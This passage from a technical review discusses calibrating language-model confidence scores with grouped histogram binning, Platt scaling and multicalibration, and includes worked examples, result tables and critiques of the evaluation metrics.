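| Binning by part | 0.197, 0.198 | 0.197, 0.345 |
| Common curve, then binning by part | 0.160, 0.217 | 0.161, 0.227 |
| Hierarchical curve, then binning by part | 0.149, 0.306 | 0.151, 0.300 |

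The hierarchical version also had a lower group error than Platt scaling when the models stated their confidence in words. Plain binning by part did worse than Platt scaling in one of the four MMLU settings.

Two of these results are hard to explain, so the differences may be weaker evidence for grouping than they seem. The version with a common curve doesn't capture how accuracy differs between parts, because it averages values from the same curve in every part. Grouping changes only its bin edges. Knowledge of the topics therefore can't explain why its group error for Mistral is 0.160, compared with 0.362 for ordinary scaling-binning.

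The group error of 0.352 for ungrouped histogram binning is also implausibly large. If its outputs were calibrated overall, the accuracy of groups above the output and groups below it would have to differ by at least 70 percentage points on average. Text embeddings are unlikely to separate right from wrong answers that sharply. Many of the test groups may have been very small, which would inflate the measured error. In a group with one test answer, even a perfectly calibrated output of 0.3 has a measured error of 0.3 or 0.7. The true benefit of grouping is probably smaller than the table indicates.

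### Why Platt scaling lowers the selective-answering score

Platt scaling halves the area under the accuracy-confidence curve, even though it preserves the order of the scores when its slope is positive. The area falls because it depends on absolute thresholds. A system that accepts a fixed number of top-ranked answers accepts the same ones before and after Platt scaling, so its accuracy doesn't change.

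Manggala and colleagues take thresholds between 0 and 1, find the accuracy of the answers with confidence above each threshold, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.9. Its accuracy is 0.3 at every threshold below 0.9. If accuracy counts as zero where no answers remain, the area is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Correcting every score to 0.3 makes the scores perfectly calibrated and reduces the area to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

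Overconfidence therefore raises this measure, so the fall for Platt scaling doesn't show that its outputs collapsed into a few values or ranked answers worse. The rise for the hierarchical version is more encouraging, because its outputs had to be lower than the raw scores on average. It suggests that the groups helped to identify some answers that warranted high confidence. But Manggala and colleagues also chose the tree depth and bin sizes to maximise this area on held-out data. The Brier score or the area under the ROC curve would be a fairer test.

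### Groups that overlap

A kd-tree puts each answer in exactly one part, but a question can be both medical and difficult. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. The paper proves that for any collection of large groups, some predictor is approximately multicalibrated and only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

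Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied this to language models. They formed groups by clustering the embeddings of the questions, or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a question requires high-school knowledge. The basic algorithm, iterative grouped histogram binning, works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$ and round all scores to a grid with steps of about $\alpha$.
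2. For each combination of a group and a score value, find the gap $\Delta$ between accuracy and score, and the share $P$ of all answers that belong to it.
3. Add $\Delta$ to the scores in the combination with the largest $P\Delta^2$, and round again.
4. Repeat until, for every group, the group's share of all answers times its average squared gap is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose four equally common types of question all have a score of 0.8, and the groups are "medical" and "difficult".

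| Type of question | True accuracy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and difficult | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difficult only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Medical only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first round lowers the scores of all the difficult questions to 0.6, their average accuracy. The second corrects the scores of medical questions now at 0.6, and the third corrects those of the difficult questions still at 0.6. The two groups have produced three different outputs. The score for questions in neither group is still wrong, but adding a group that contains all questions would fix it.

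The algorithm stops after fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, because each correction reduces the squared error. In practice the bound is very loose. With $\alpha=0.1$ the algorithm takes fewer than 400 rounds, but the condition allows a group with half of all answers to be off by 0.45. Limiting the error to 0.1 in a group with a tenth of the answers requires $\alpha=0.001$, which raises the bound to four million rounds.

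Long before that, the algorithm may be fitting noise, since each correction can be based on only a few answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore developed an improved version that corrects all the scores above or below a value together, uses a Platt curve instead of a constant shift, and stops when the Brier score on held-out answers no longer improves or when the next correction would cover too few answers.

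The experiments tested four open models from 2022 and 2023 on six datasets, using a True/False self-check as the confidence score. The table shows the average Brier score on three of the datasets.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.305 | 0.280 | 0.476 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Platt scaling, no groups | 0.228 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
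| Iterative grouped binning | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.305 |
| Improved version | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| Logistic regression with one shift per group | 0.224 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

The basic algorithm did worse than ungrouped histogram binning on all six datasets. The improved version did better than Platt scaling on most of them, but never by more than 0.0043. Logistic regression, which only shifts each group's scores, did about as well. On these models, grouping helped only slightly, and the benefit didn't depend on binning.

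### Tests on newer models

Grouping helped more in the October 2026 experiments by Fedorova and colleagues. They applied iterative grouped histogram binning to the answers of Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They grouped the answers by topic and by features of the reasoning. To identify these features, a second language model answered questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table shows the Brier score on held-out answers.

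| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Binning by topic improved on ungrouped binning on all four datasets, most of all on PopQA. On the other three, reasoning groups helped more than topic groups, and combining the two was almost no different from using reasoning groups alone.

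Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a topic. Among computer-security answers to which the topic-based calibrator gave 70% to 80% confidence, the average confidence was 76% and the accuracy 75%. But accuracy was only 50% for answers whose reasoning included several plausible candidates, and 91% for the remaining 53.

The reasoning groups add information that the original score lacked, so part of the improvement comes from better inputs rather than from the binning. The main comparison doesn't include a parametric map that uses the same groups, and such a map might have done as well. The method also requires access to the reasoning and a second model to read it.

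A separate grouping step can also waste labeled data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which ordinary calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, sometimes achieved better multicalibration than methods that set data aside for a separate multicalibration step.

How much topics matter seems to vary between models and datasets. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, studied 12 language models on four datasets without choosing groups in advance. They trained a small network to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbours. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. In other combinations,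 the model was about equally overconfident everywhere, and a single map could correct most of the error.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration in this study but often made well-calibrated regions worse. Correcting each region separately avoided this, and its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was larger when the regions varied more. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the study used the same estimates to define the regions and to correct them.
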